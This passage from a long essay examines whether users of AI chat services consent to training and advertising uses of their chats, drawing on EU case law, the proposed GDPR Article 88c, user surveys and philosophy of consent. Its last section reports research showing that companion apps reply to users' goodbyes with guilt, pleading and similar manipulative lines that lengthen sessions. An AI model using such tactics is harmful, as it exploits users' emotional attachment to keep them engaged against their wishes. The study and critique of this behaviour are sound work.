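The Court of Justice of the European Union, which makes the final decision on what the GDPR means, has considered these ideas in three important cases.

*Planet49* (2019) was about a German company's online lottery. The entry page had a pre-ticked box allowing cookies that would track people's browsing for advertising. The Court held that entrants who left the tick in place hadn't consented, because nobody could establish objectively whether they had agreed or had never noticed the box. It also rejected Planet49's argument that entrants had shown agreement by pressing the button to take part, since a company can't infer consent to one thing from an action taken for another purpose. This is the closest precedent for Ruth's message, because entrants pressed the button as deliberately as people press "send", but did so to enter a lottery.

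In *Orange Romania* (2020), a mobile phone company kept copies of its customers' identity documents and relied on a clause in their signed contracts saying they had agreed to this. The Court held that the company had to prove consent, and that a signed contract didn't prove it if staff had ticked the consent box before the customer signed, or if the wording could mislead customers into thinking they had to agree to get a phone contract. It also objected to making customers who refused fill in an extra form. Ruth faced a milder version of this imbalance. She could carry on with no effort, but to refuse she had to follow a link and find a switch.

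*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) began when Germany's competition authority ordered Meta to stop requiring Facebook users to let it combine their Facebook data with data from other websites and apps. The Court held that people can validly consent even to a dominant company, though the company's dominance counts against finding their consent valid. Users must be free to refuse each use of data that the service doesn't need, without giving up the service entirely. The company may have to offer them an equivalent version without those uses, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

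The Court also held that, although Facebook is free, users can't reasonably expect it to process their data for personalised advertising without their consent. This undermines the comparison with checkers, because common knowledge that ads pay for free services isn't agreement under the GDPR.

### Explicit consent for health

Unless an exception applies, Article 9 bars companies from processing certain kinds of sensitive data, including data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. The exception most relevant to an AI agent is explicit consent. Ruth's message about waking every night would probably count as health data, and the category can include facts a company infers from less obvious messages.

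*Explicit* means that the person has to state her consent. The EDPB accepts a screen with "yes" and "no" boxes and the words "I, hereby, consent to the processing of my data". It doesn't accept "It is clear to me that my data will be processed", because someone can know about the processing without permitting it. Clicking "Got it" on X's update notice doesn't show permission either. For medical records, the EDPB suggests that the person reply "I agree" to an email and then confirm by clicking a link or entering a code.

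A company may process ordinary data without consent when it must do so to provide a service the person asked for. Article 9 has no such exception, as the EDPB points out. In its example, an airline must get explicit consent to use information about a disabled passenger's health even when she has asked for help boarding the plane. By the same logic, Ruth's company needs explicit consent just to answer her question about sleep, although she obviously wanted it to read the question.

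European law is stricter here than ordinary morality. When Ruth asked her question, she gave the company permission to process it, as clearly as a patient gives a doctor permission to examine her throat by opening her mouth. The stricter rule is much easier to justify for advertising, which she hadn't asked for and in which the company could use her insomnia to sell her things.

### Using chats without consent

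Even without Ruth's consent, the company may be able to use her data if it has another legal basis. For a private company, the main alternatives are contract and legitimate interest.

A company may process data when this is necessary to perform its contract with a user. The EDPB interprets "necessary" strictly, requiring a direct and objective link between the data and the service, such as an address for a delivery. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court asked whether the processing was objectively indispensable to what the user had signed up for. Processing Ruth's recipe questions to answer them passes that test, and saving them in a history she can return to probably does too. Training doesn't seem to pass, because OpenAI provides the same kind of service to businesses and, by default, doesn't train on their chats.

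Meta showed Europeans personalised ads for five years without valid consent by claiming other legal bases. When the GDPR took effect, Meta argued that the ads were part of its contract with users. The Irish regulator, under instructions from the EDPB, rejected this argument and fined Meta €390 million in January 2023. Meta switched to legitimate interest in April, but the Court's ruling in July undermined that basis too. In November, Meta began offering Europeans a choice between agreeing to personalised ads and paying for a subscription.

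The EDPB forbids companies that asked for consent from switching retrospectively to legitimate interest when the consent turns out to be invalid. But a company that chooses legitimate interest from the start never has to ask for consent. This gives companies a reason not to ask, since users could refuse or withdraw their consent later.

To rely on legitimate interest, a company must pass a three-step test. It must have a lawful and clearly defined interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. The EDPB applied this test to AI models in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. It concluded that companies can sometimes rely on legitimate interest to develop AI models, and gave developing a conversational agent that helps users as an example of an acceptable interest.

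Necessity is harder to show. The company has to consider whether it could get the same result with less personal data or none. For instance, it might train on chats from volunteers, or remove names and other identifying details first. OpenAI's free opt-out would count against it here.

The balance depends heavily on what people can reasonably expect. The EDPB warned that a company can't create an expectation of AI training just by mentioning it in a privacy policy. It listed measures that could help the company, such as removing identifying details, letting people object before training begins, and preventing the model from repeating personal data. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* argues that people generally don't expect companies to train models on their data, and that the right to object is largely theoretical once training is over. So people need to be told about training on their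 chats, and be able to refuse, before it begins.

The Higher Regional Court in Cologne applied the test in May 2025, when a consumer organisation from North Rhine-Westphalia asked it to stop Meta from training its AI on posts that adults had made public on Facebook and Instagram. The court refused. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest and no less intrusive alternative that would be equally effective. Meta had told users about the plan in advance, and they could object or make their posts private. Because the application was urgent, the court made only a preliminary assessment.

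The ruling helps AI companies, but it gives only limited support for training on private chats. Users had chosen to publish the posts in question, and search engines could already find them. Ruth told her agent about her sleep in a conversation she had no reason to think anyone else would read. The court also reasoned that when users post sensitive facts about themselves publicly, the Article 9 exception for data people have made public applies, but that reasoning doesn't extend to a private message to an AI agent.

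A company that gave users a prominent warning and a free way to opt out, and kept health chats out of its training data, might well pass the test. One that put the opt-out switch behind a link, as Ruth's company did with ads, would be less likely to. If Ruth found out in Lyon that the company was profiling her for advertising, she could object, and the GDPR would require it to stop using her data for direct marketing. To object to training, she would have to give reasons relating to her own situation, and the company could try to show compelling grounds to continue.

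### Article 88c

The European Commission wants to settle the argument about legitimate interest by adding a provision on AI to the GDPR. On 19 November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The proposed Article 88c would let companies rely on legitimate interest, under certain conditions, to use personal data for training or operating AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

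In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion. Agence Europe (2026) reported that they supported the idea if it came with safeguards, while the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* summarise them as seeing no need for it. Both accounts can be true, because the EDPB had already accepted that companies can use this basis for AI.

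The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, then changed their minds twice. In a compromise text dated 15 April, they explicitly opposed the article. Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* that by 21 May a new draft again suggested that AI could rely on legitimate interest. But the drafters put this in a recital, which helps to interpret the law but does not create a rule.

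Business groups wanted the full article back. In a September letter, published as IVSZ's *Getting the Digital Omnibus right* (2026), they argued that a recital would let each country interpret the law differently, and that long and uncertain assessments were discouraging smaller European firms from building AI. That month the privacy group noyb published a leaked draft from Ireland, which was chairing the Council. The draft revived the provision as Article 88bis, according to noyb's *AI* (2026).

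The Council agreed its position on 21 October with the article included. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that the article would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected, who would keep the right to object.

None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that the European Parliament expected to agree its position in February 2027, after which it must negotiate with the Council. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Rudl also reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text. noyb counts Germany among the text's supporters, perhaps because Germany had pushed for looser rules on AI before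 it opposed the package as a whole.

Max Schrems, who founded noyb, calls the article a "digital expropriation of Europeans". His group argues that it would presume a company's interest outweighs people's rights whenever AI is involved, and that the safeguards the Council mentions would apply anyway. Some experts who would have to apply the law are also uneasy. Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reported that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish finance opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without prior consent. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Digital Regulation*, sees the Commission's version as a useful clarification rather than a fundamental change of policy.

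noyb is right that the Council's safeguards add little to existing law. But its claim that using data for AI would automatically be lawful goes too far if the balancing test survives, as Cornelißen says it does. The greater uncertainty is about the word "operate". OpenAI already uses a language model to match ads to conversations, so a company might argue that choosing ads is part of operating an AI system. It would still have to get past the Court's finding that people don't expect personalised advertising without their consent.

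The Council's text also has a narrow exception for sensitive data. Companies could keep health information that accidentally ended up in training data, but would have to delete it if they found it. If they couldn't delete it, they would have to stop it from appearing in the model's answers or reaching anyone else. According to the industry letter, the September draft did not extend this exception to anything people tell a model once it is in use. The signatories objected that companies can't control what users disclose. If the final law keeps that exclusion, Ruth's company might be able to train on her recipes without asking her, but it would still generally need her explicit consent to train on what she wrote about her sleep.

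## Can people consent to terms they do not read or understand?

When Ruth signed up in March, she accepted terms and a privacy policy that she hadn't opened. American and European law treat this kind of acceptance differently, and neither settles whether a person can really consent to something she has never read about. The answer depends on how much she needs to know and how much people already know without reading.

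### Fifty minutes of reading

Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch describe the best-known experiment on unread terms in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020). They asked 543 university students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Of these students, 74% chose a quick way to join that skipped the privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on it, and all the students spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms of service. 98% of the students missed clauses that let NameDrop pass their data to employers and the National Security Agency and take their first-born child as payment.

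NameDrop's two documents came to about 12,300 words, which would take 49 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, an ordinary speed for an adult. If an AI agent's terms and privacy policy are about that length, someone who uses ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot would need almost two and a half hours to read all three sets. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) found that fewer than 5% of weekly users in the United Kingdom used only one agent. At the same length per account, a person with 40 online accounts of all kinds would need about 33 hours, and more each time a company changed its terms.

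It is therefore unreasonable to expect people to read everything they accept. But 49 minutes of reading is not much for a service that someone uses most evenings for eight months, so length alone doesn't excuse Ruth from reading one agent's terms. A better excuse is that she might not have learned much from them. King and colleagues found companies writing that they "may" train on chats when they appeared to be doing so already.

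Even careful readers struggle to understand AI services' terms. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the 21 documents containing the terms that six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, offered European consumers in November 2025. Two people separately read each service's terms, looking for answers to the same list of questions. In 57 cases only one of them reported an answer, and in another 29 they reported different answers. To settle each case, they had to go back to the documents with a colleague who had experience of legal terms.

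Pandit and colleagues also found that all six companies promised 30 days' notice of new terms but kept the right to change the service itself without notice. OpenAI describes what it does with chats in its privacy policy, but its terms stated that the policy "does not form part of these Terms". A European who had read all the terms would therefore not have agreed to anything in the policy by accepting them.

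### What users know

People can learn about a company's practices from the news, friends or a settings page without reading its documents. Surveys suggest that many know something about training but much less about the company's other practices.

Grosse and Ebert surveyed a representative sample of 3,270 British adults in the summer of 2024 and analysed answers from 906 who used an AI agent at least once a week. Of these users, 53.8% did not know that companies could use their data to improve a model, and another 10.5% believed that companies didn't. When asked whether they could opt out, 76.5% were unsure and 14.1% knew that they could.

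*Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) found greater awareness. It surveyed 211 people in Britain who used an agent at least monthly, and 75.8% had heard of companies training models on users' chats. The wording of the question may explain much of the difference, since people can have heard of the practice without realising that their own agent's maker follows it.

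Fewer of the 211 had heard of other uses, and only 39.8% knew that staff read chats. Malki's team also described a company that sells insights from a sick user's chats to advertisers, who then show her remedies, and 39.3% had heard of something like it. This scenario is worse than what OpenAI describes, since OpenAI says it doesn't give chats to advertisers, but it is closer to Ruth's situation than anything in the other surveys. Just 23.7% said they had read the privacy policy of an agent they used.

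Some people also misunderstood the controls. When Malki and colleagues showed participants a switch for opting out of training, 36% thought it would remove what the model had already learned from their chats. Almost half thought deleting their chat history would do the same. These users would know how to refuse but would misunderstand the effect of refusing.

The most recent figures come from a June 2026 survey of 1,944 American adults by DuckDuckGo, which has an interest in the results because it promotes itself on privacy and offers a rival AI service. According to DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, 53% didn't know, or weren't sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default, and 43% were unaware of all six practices it asked about. CyberInsider reports that these practices included human review and different rules for free and paid accounts. The respondents came from an online panel, with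 quotas for age, gender and region but no weighting of the results, according to PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* (2026).

DuckDuckGo's 53% is very close to the British figure from two years earlier. The questions and countries differ, so the two surveys can't establish a trend, but they give no sign that publicity about training has solved the problem.

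*Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (Ive, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) states in its abstract that 76% of participants lacked an understanding of basic privacy risks, but its results don't support this. The 41 participants, mostly from university computer science circles, chose from a list of three risks, and 95% were aware of at least one. The only 76% that follows from the paper's tables is the share of participants who took no more than one step to protect their privacy while chatting. That figure measures behaviour, and people can understand a risk but do little about it.

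For the same reason, what people type doesn't reliably show what they know. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to share their data in return for free access to a chatbot. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, software detected personal details in more than 70% of queries. Almost 15% touched on other sensitive matters, such as drug use or sexual preferences. The 70% figure overstates the problem, because the software counted the names of organisations and could not reliably separate real people from characters in stories. Mireshghallah and colleagues say they can't tell whether users were unaware of the risks or knowingly traded privacy for access.

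### What happens when people find out

*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) reports a small experiment on what people do once they are shown the privacy controls. Ten computing students used a copy of ChatGPT for everyday tasks, such as sorting emails or finding a clause in a housing contract. The material contained many invented names, addresses and social security numbers. The students didn't know that the study was about privacy. In their first session, eight showed no sign of thinking about privacy, and none of the ten used the privacy settings, which were in the same place as in ChatGPT.

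In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a message containing certain personal details. The panel offered to disguise these details and had shortcuts to the settings for training and memory. Eight students explored the settings and five used at least one.

Four of the nine people opted out of training and five left it on. One of those five first said she would opt out, but decided to keep sharing her data after reading the description. So telling people more won't always turn them against a company.

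Nezhad and colleagues give a good reason not to treat an untouched setting as a decision. The students who ignored the training switch in the first session turned out to have different views about it in the second. A company looking only at its records of the first session would have seen ten people who had left training on. The study can't tell us what most users would choose, because it involved only ten students, who handled made-up data and had all already practised without the panel.

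### Agreeing without the details

Companies can reply that consent doesn't require being fully informed. Passengers don't read the railway's rules, and few borrowers could explain how a bank calculates their interest.

Karl Llewellyn, the law professor who led the drafting of America's Uniform Commercial Code, acknowledged in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960) that customers don't agree to the individual clauses of a standard form. He argued that a customer does agree to the few terms she has discussed and to the general kind of deal, and that she gives "blanket assent" to any other terms on the form that aren't unreasonable or indecent and don't undermine the ones she discussed.

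Llewellyn's theory is an attractive account of what Ruth did in March. She wanted a free AI agent that would help with letters and recipes, and she presumably expected it to come with rules. She could sensibly leave the company to write ordinary rules about abuse, passwords or backups. But a company that relies on the theory has to accept its limits. Blanket assent wouldn't cover a clause that let the company publish her conversations, however clearly the clause was written.

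A person may also prefer not to know. A patient can ask her surgeon to spare her the details of an operation, and making her listen would be disrespectful. Someone who decides not to spend 49 minutes reading a privacy policy she can't change is making a similar, sensible decision. Ruth, for example, saw "Learn more" on the banner and chose not to read further.

This defence works if Ruth knew roughly what she was choosing not to learn. The patient knows that she is having an operation and that she could call it off. Ruth knew that the link led to more information about ads, but nothing on the banner suggested that it also led to a way to refuse them, so she can't have chosen not to learn about that option.

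In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich argue that to give valid consent, a person needs to know only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. They don't require her to understand the risks or the other person's purpose. In one of their examples, a doctor carefully explains an experimental cancer treatment to a patient, Miguel, who agrees to it. A week later, he is surprised when the doctor mentions risks, because he had assumed that anything a doctor gave him was safe. On their account, his consent can still be valid, because he knew that he was letting her inject him with an experimental drug.

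A person can know roughly what they are consenting to and still misunderstand a detail that would have changed their decision. Millum and Bromwich imagine a man called Vincent, who agrees to let his doctor take a muscle sample from his arm with a needle. He pictures the kind used for blood tests, but the doctor will use a much wider one. The form he signed describes the wider needle, and he would have refused if he had known about it.

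Whether he has consented depends on what each of them meant by "needle". If he understood it to mean any medical needle, he has agreed to the wide one, though it is an unpleasant surprise. If he thought she meant the blood-test kind but she meant any medical needle, he has agreed only to the blood-test kind. If he thought she meant the blood-test kind but she specifically meant the wide one, they have misunderstood each other and he hasn't agreed to any needle.

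Although Millum and Bromwich require so little understanding, they hold that concealment can invalidate consent, which would limit what companies can hide. Suppose Miguel's doctor knows about a further risk and deliberately keeps quiet. His consent is then invalid because she has controlled his decision by withholding something she had reason to think he would care about. If nobody knew of the risk, his consent would be valid, even though he would be just as ignorant. It would also be valid if he were terrified of beards and she hadn't thought to mention that the lead researcher had one.

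Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) doubt that broad terms of service can secure true consent. They report in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* that scholars of consent generally agree that uninformed consent isn't true consent. *Beyond PII* (2025) summarises studies in which people's misunderstandings of how language models work, such as believing that the models operate like search engines, limited their ability to give informed consent.

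The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Millum and Bromwich accept that asking for informed consent in medicine has purposes besides getting permission, such as helping patients protect themselves and make good decisions, and that these may require much more knowledge than permission does. A user who doesn't know that models can memorise text may decide badly about training, but she can still permit it if she knows that a company is asking to train on her chats and that she can say no. Most of the 906 users in Grosse and Ebert's survey didn't know that they could say no.

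### Radin on boilerplate

Margaret Jane Radin, another American law professor, attacks blanket assent in *Boilerplate* (2013), her book about standard contract terms. She thinks lawyers have stretched the idea of agreement from actual agreement to signs of assent, then to blanket assent, and finally to the mere chance to find out that terms exist. They now apply the word to people who have no idea that they have given anything up, and in her view those people haven't consented at all. She also objects that when companies across an industry use similar forms to remove rights that legislators created, such as access to the courts, they in effect rewrite the law.

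Defenders of standard terms answer that a company can't negotiate with a billion users one at a time, and that standard terms keep services cheap. They add that the few customers who read the terms may protect the rest, because a company that doesn't want to lose those readers has to offer everyone decent terms. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tested this idea in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014) by tracking visitors to software companies' websites. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, which seems too few to pressure sellers into offering better terms.

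King's team, Christakis and various campaign groups study AI agents' terms and publish what they find, so ordinary users don't depend entirely on their own reading. But users benefit only if the company responds to criticism or they can easily leave. Thirty-six organisations objected to Meta's announcement about chats and ads, but Meta went ahead.

Efficiency may be a good reason for courts to enforce standard terms, but it doesn't show that anyone agreed to them. Llewellyn's theory has the same problem. The customer hasn't seen the unread clauses, so a judge has to decide which ones are reasonable. The customer is then bound mainly because the clause is fair, and her assent shows little more than that she wanted the service.

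Radin's argument is strongest against terms people would never guess and weaker against practices they already know about. Three-quarters of the people in Malki's survey had heard of training. Few had heard of staff reading chats, but 91% thought it possible once it was described to them. Such users can't claim to be astonished by these practices, but that doesn't mean they have given permission for them.

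### The privacy paradox

A company could argue from what people do rather than from the documents. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. While 82% regarded their chats as sensitive, 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. Researchers call this kind of gap between what people say and what they do the privacy paradox. If actions reveal what people want, users want the service more than they want privacy, and their complaints in surveys are weak evidence to the contrary.

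Ignorance doesn't fully explain the gap. In Malki's survey, 61 people knew they could opt out of training, but only 15 had. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises another study, of chatbots that take part in group chats. Many people underestimated how much those chatbots could see, but even the best-informed users typically kept using them because they were useful. These users are probably the best evidence for the companies, since they knew what they were accepting.

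Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, argues in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021) that people who say they value privacy but give away personal information are not contradicting themselves. Their stated view is a general attitude, but when they hand over a piece of information they are judging one risk in one setting, and they may correctly decide that it is small. Solove also thinks that nobody can manage their privacy across hundreds of organisations, so failing to do it doesn't show indifference.

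His argument works well for someone like Ruth, who had an urgent question and no particular risk in mind, but less well for someone who knows that her agent's maker trains on chats and that she can turn this off for free, yet leaves it on. Her choice is about a specific practice, and opting out is easy. Unless she has given up hope that such settings work, it is fair to infer that she doesn't much mind.

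Malki's team also asked how worried people were about each practice, and the answers help show when that inference is safe. About 74% were not at all or only slightly concerned about training, so it isn't surprising that few of them had opted out. In the advertising scenario, however, only 7.6% were unconcerned about health chats leading to targeted ads, and 52% chose one of the two highest levels of concern.

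Even if a company is right that its users accept training, it can't assume they also accept ads based on their illnesses. Users may not accept training everywhere, since 58% of the Americans in DuckDuckGo's survey were uncomfortable with it.

Continuing to use a service shows, at most, that a person prefers the whole package to going without, not what she thinks of each part. Tran and colleagues asked ChatGPT users to rate different ways of sharing chats, and they consistently rejected combining chats with other personal data to improve their experience online. The users gave up nothing by rejecting a hypothetical practice, so some might accept it if refusing meant losing something. To find out, a company would have to offer them that choice.

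### What ordinary people call consent

Public opinion gives the companies some unexpected support. In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), Roseanna Sommers, a legal scholar and psychologist, describes experiments in which people read short stories about somebody who agrees to something because of a lie, then said whether that person had consented. The more than two dozen stories covered sex, surgery, medical research, police searches and contracts. Most people said that the victim had consented, although most philosophers think that serious deception makes consent invalid. People were less inclined to say so when the lie was about the basic nature of the act.

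In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud* (2020), Sommers and Meirav Furth-Matzkin asked people about hypothetical cases in which a seller lies about a product and the customer signs, without reading, a contract that contradicts the lie. Respondents without legal training tended to think that the customer had consented to the written terms and that a court would enforce them, but legally trained respondents disagreed.

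If ordinary people think someone can consent to a contract she hasn't read, even when the seller has lied about it, they might well think Ruth consented to terms nobody lied to her about. Their view matters because what an action communicates depends partly on how people usually understand it. A theory of consent would also be of little use to a company or its customers if only philosophers recognised it.

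But the experiments don't show that these people gave permission. Someone can say that a deceived patient "consented", meaning only that the patient said yes, and still believe that the surgeon wronged him. People may also regard fine print as binding because they have learned from experience that companies usually win. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers found that fine print made people less willing to complain or take legal action. If people accept unread terms because they have learned that companies usually win, companies can't treat that acceptance as independent evidence that the terms are fair.

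In these stories, too, the person says yes or signs something, whereas in November Ruth only closed a banner, so people may judge her differently. The public also cares whether users are informed. Tran's participants found it more acceptable to share chats when the user had given informed consent, and most of the other details the researchers varied made no difference.

### What Ruth could leave unread

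Ruth could consent without reading most of the documents. She doesn't need to know which company hosts the chats, how long a safety score stays on file or how an advertising auction works. If she noticed the line under the "Continue" button in March, she knew she was accepting terms and could refuse by not signing up. Llewellyn would say that she gave blanket assent to anything ordinary in them. Millum and Bromwich would reach much the same conclusion, because she and the company both understood that she was accepting the usual arrangements for a free online service.

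The clause that lets the company change the terms and treat further use as acceptance is a harder case. Such clauses are common, but if she didn't know about this one, she couldn't know in November that typing would count as agreement. The clause therefore undermines Millum and Bromwich's first requirement unless the company reminds her of it whenever it applies.

The banner did not remind her. Nor did it mention the switch, so she didn't know how to refuse, which is their second requirement.

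What Ruth was supposedly consenting to is also unclear because "your chats", like Vincent's needle, can mean more than one thing. If she took it to mean everything she had ever typed, she understood the company correctly, and her later surprise at an ad for sleeping pills wouldn't change that. She may instead have imagined ads for saucepans next to her recipes. In that case, even if she had known she was being asked to agree, she would have permitted only the use of chats like the ones about recipes.

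Neither the company's banner nor the page behind it mentioned health. Malki's results suggest that a sensible company would expect many users to care about health more than almost anything else it could tell them about. On Millum and Bromwich's account, the omission would invalidate her consent only if it affected her decision. If she would have continued anyway, the company would have treated her disrespectfully, but the omission would not be the reason her consent failed.

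A yes-or-no question that mentioned her old chats and her health would have closed these gaps and met all three of Millum and Bromwich's requirements. She would not have had to read 12,300 words or open the privacy policy.

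## Is the choice to keep talking free?

A clear yes-or-no question would have told Ruth what she was agreeing to. But her "yes" would count for little if she had no realistic way to say no, or if the company had pressured or manipulated her into saying it. The same doubts apply when the company treats her messages as a yes, because it matters why she kept sending them.

### Threats, bad options and pressure on the will

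Coercion is the clearest way to invalidate consent. In *Coercion* (1987), the American political philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that one person coerces another if he proposes to leave her worse off than she has a right to be unless she agrees, and she has no reasonable alternative to agreeing. A robber with a gun meets both conditions. A shop that won't hand over a coat until the customer pays fails the first, however cold she is, because she has no right to a free coat.

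People can also lack an acceptable alternative when nobody has threatened them. In *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), Serena Olsaretti imagines Daisy, who lives in a desert city. Daisy is free to leave and would like to, but she stays because she would die on the way. Wendy lives in a city with an electrified fence and cannot get out, but she has everything she wants there and has never wished to leave. Olsaretti holds that a choice is not voluntary if a person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative, so Wendy stays voluntarily and Daisy does not.

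Even so, consent can be valid when the alternatives are terrible. If a patient will die unless surgeons amputate her leg, Wertheimer would say her consent still gives them permission. They did not cause her illness, and refusing to accept her consent would only harm her. So the source of the pressure matters as well as its strength.

Having to go to a lot of trouble to leave, as when changing banks, doesn't normally undermine consent. Simmons's condition rules out only extremely harmful consequences of leaving.

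Influence on the will changes what a person is moved to do without changing her options. Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), describes an addict who takes a drug while wishing that his craving did not move him. Nobody is threatening him, but his taking the drug is poor evidence that he approves of taking it. A dealer who had deliberately caused the craving would have an especially weak claim that the addict had agreed.

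### What it costs to leave

Ruth could find another agent within minutes, but it wouldn't remember what she had told this one, so she would have to repeat herself. In Lyon, European law might entitle her to take a copy of her messages with her, but not the conclusions the company had drawn from them.

The loss may matter less than people expect. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), British adults talked to an AI model every weekday for four weeks. Those whose model could draw on their earlier chats found it no more engaging, likeable or helpful than the others found theirs. But participants talked for only five to ten minutes a day, on assigned subjects, so they had less to lose than Ruth.

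A user who dislikes ads could try Claude, which Anthropic advertised as ad-free. Switching would help less if she objected to training, because all six developers in King's study appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Choosing one of them therefore doesn't show that she likes the default. She still has an acceptable alternative if she can turn training off, as most of these companies allow, and knows about the option.

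When an employer or school requires someone to use a particular agent, the pressure comes from a third party. Joseph Millum argues in *Consent Under Pressure* (2014) that a third party's threat can invalidate consent if it is illegitimate and strong enough to control the decision. An employer may legitimately tell staff which software to use, so the requirement needn't be coercive. But if an employee uses the agent because her manager told her to, her use is weak evidence that she has agreed to let the software company profile her.

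Business and education plans often keep users' chats out of training. The risk is greater when a teacher or a small firm tells people to use the free version, because someone else's decision then puts them under the consumer defaults.

People attached to an AI companion can lose much more by leaving. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, whose team analysed 54,861 Reddit posts about ChatGPT and the companion app Replika from the 30 days before and after two unpopular updates. In February 2023 Replika's maker removed erotic roleplay, and in August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder than the previous model. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Some users wrote as if someone had died or left them.

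*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a related study in which Replika users said how much they would mourn various losses. They expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology on the list, and only a beloved pet ranked higher.

De Freitas acknowledges that Reddit users are probably keener than most. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, which concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots but that the evidence doesn't show true psychological attachment or addiction. De Freitas doesn't regard attachment as a problem in itself, since it can give people a sense of security, but he worries that it exposes them to whatever the company does next.

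Someone attached to an AI companion can freely choose to send a message while reluctantly accepting the data terms that come with it. A man who talks to his companion every night because he loves doing so talks voluntarily, like Wendy. If he hates the company's data terms but accepts them because he can't bear to lose the companion, he is closer to Daisy.

### The argument from an optional service

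Companies have a good reply to much of this. Nobody has a right to a free AI agent, so a company that provides one on certain terms is making an offer, not a threat, by Wertheimer's first test. A person who declines is no worse off than if the company had never made the offer. Forbidding such offers would also take away an option that many people want, including those who can't afford a subscription and would happily look at ads instead.

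The argument is convincing for new users. It is less so when a company changes the terms for existing users, who have already put time into the service. If Ruth has to accept the change or leave, leaving means giving up eight months of accumulated help. The company could answer that it never promised to run the service forever, and that if it may close the service, it may also set new conditions for continuing it. That seems right for future chats, provided she gets fair warning and time to take her old ones with her. The company has a weaker case for making the service conditional on her letting it use the old chats, because she wrote them under different terms.

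Ruth's company gave her no such ultimatum. She could have turned off the ads setting and kept everything else, so her choice was free in almost every respect, but she didn't know she had it. Meta's users did face an ultimatum, but most of them would have lost little by giving up Meta AI.

Even when the argument succeeds, it shows only that a company may set terms, not that a particular user has accepted them.

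### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Saying goodbye is one of the clearest signs that a user wants to stop talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined three collections of real chatbot conversations. They found farewells in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations, and the share could exceed half in very long ones.

The researchers then tested how six popular companion apps reply to farewells, collecting 200 replies from each. They call these "real farewells" in their abstract, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user. After it and the companion had exchanged four pairs of messages, the researchers sent a stock line such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers independently sorted the replies into six types of manipulation, or none, and almost always agreed.

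In five of the apps, 37.4% of the 1,000 answers were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellbeing and produced none. Including it lowers the overall rate to 31%. About a third of the manipulative answers suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others made the user feel guilty, mentioned something they would miss by leaving, or described grabbing them to stop them from going.

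Some of these are milder than the word "manipulative" suggests. A friend might well say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone. "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" is harder to excuse, particularly from software whose maker earns more when people stay.

To measure the effect, the researchers built an AI companion called Jessie and had 1,161 American adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Each person then said goodbye, and the researchers randomly varied Jessie's reply. People could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

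| Jessie's answer | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Guilt about abandoning her | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

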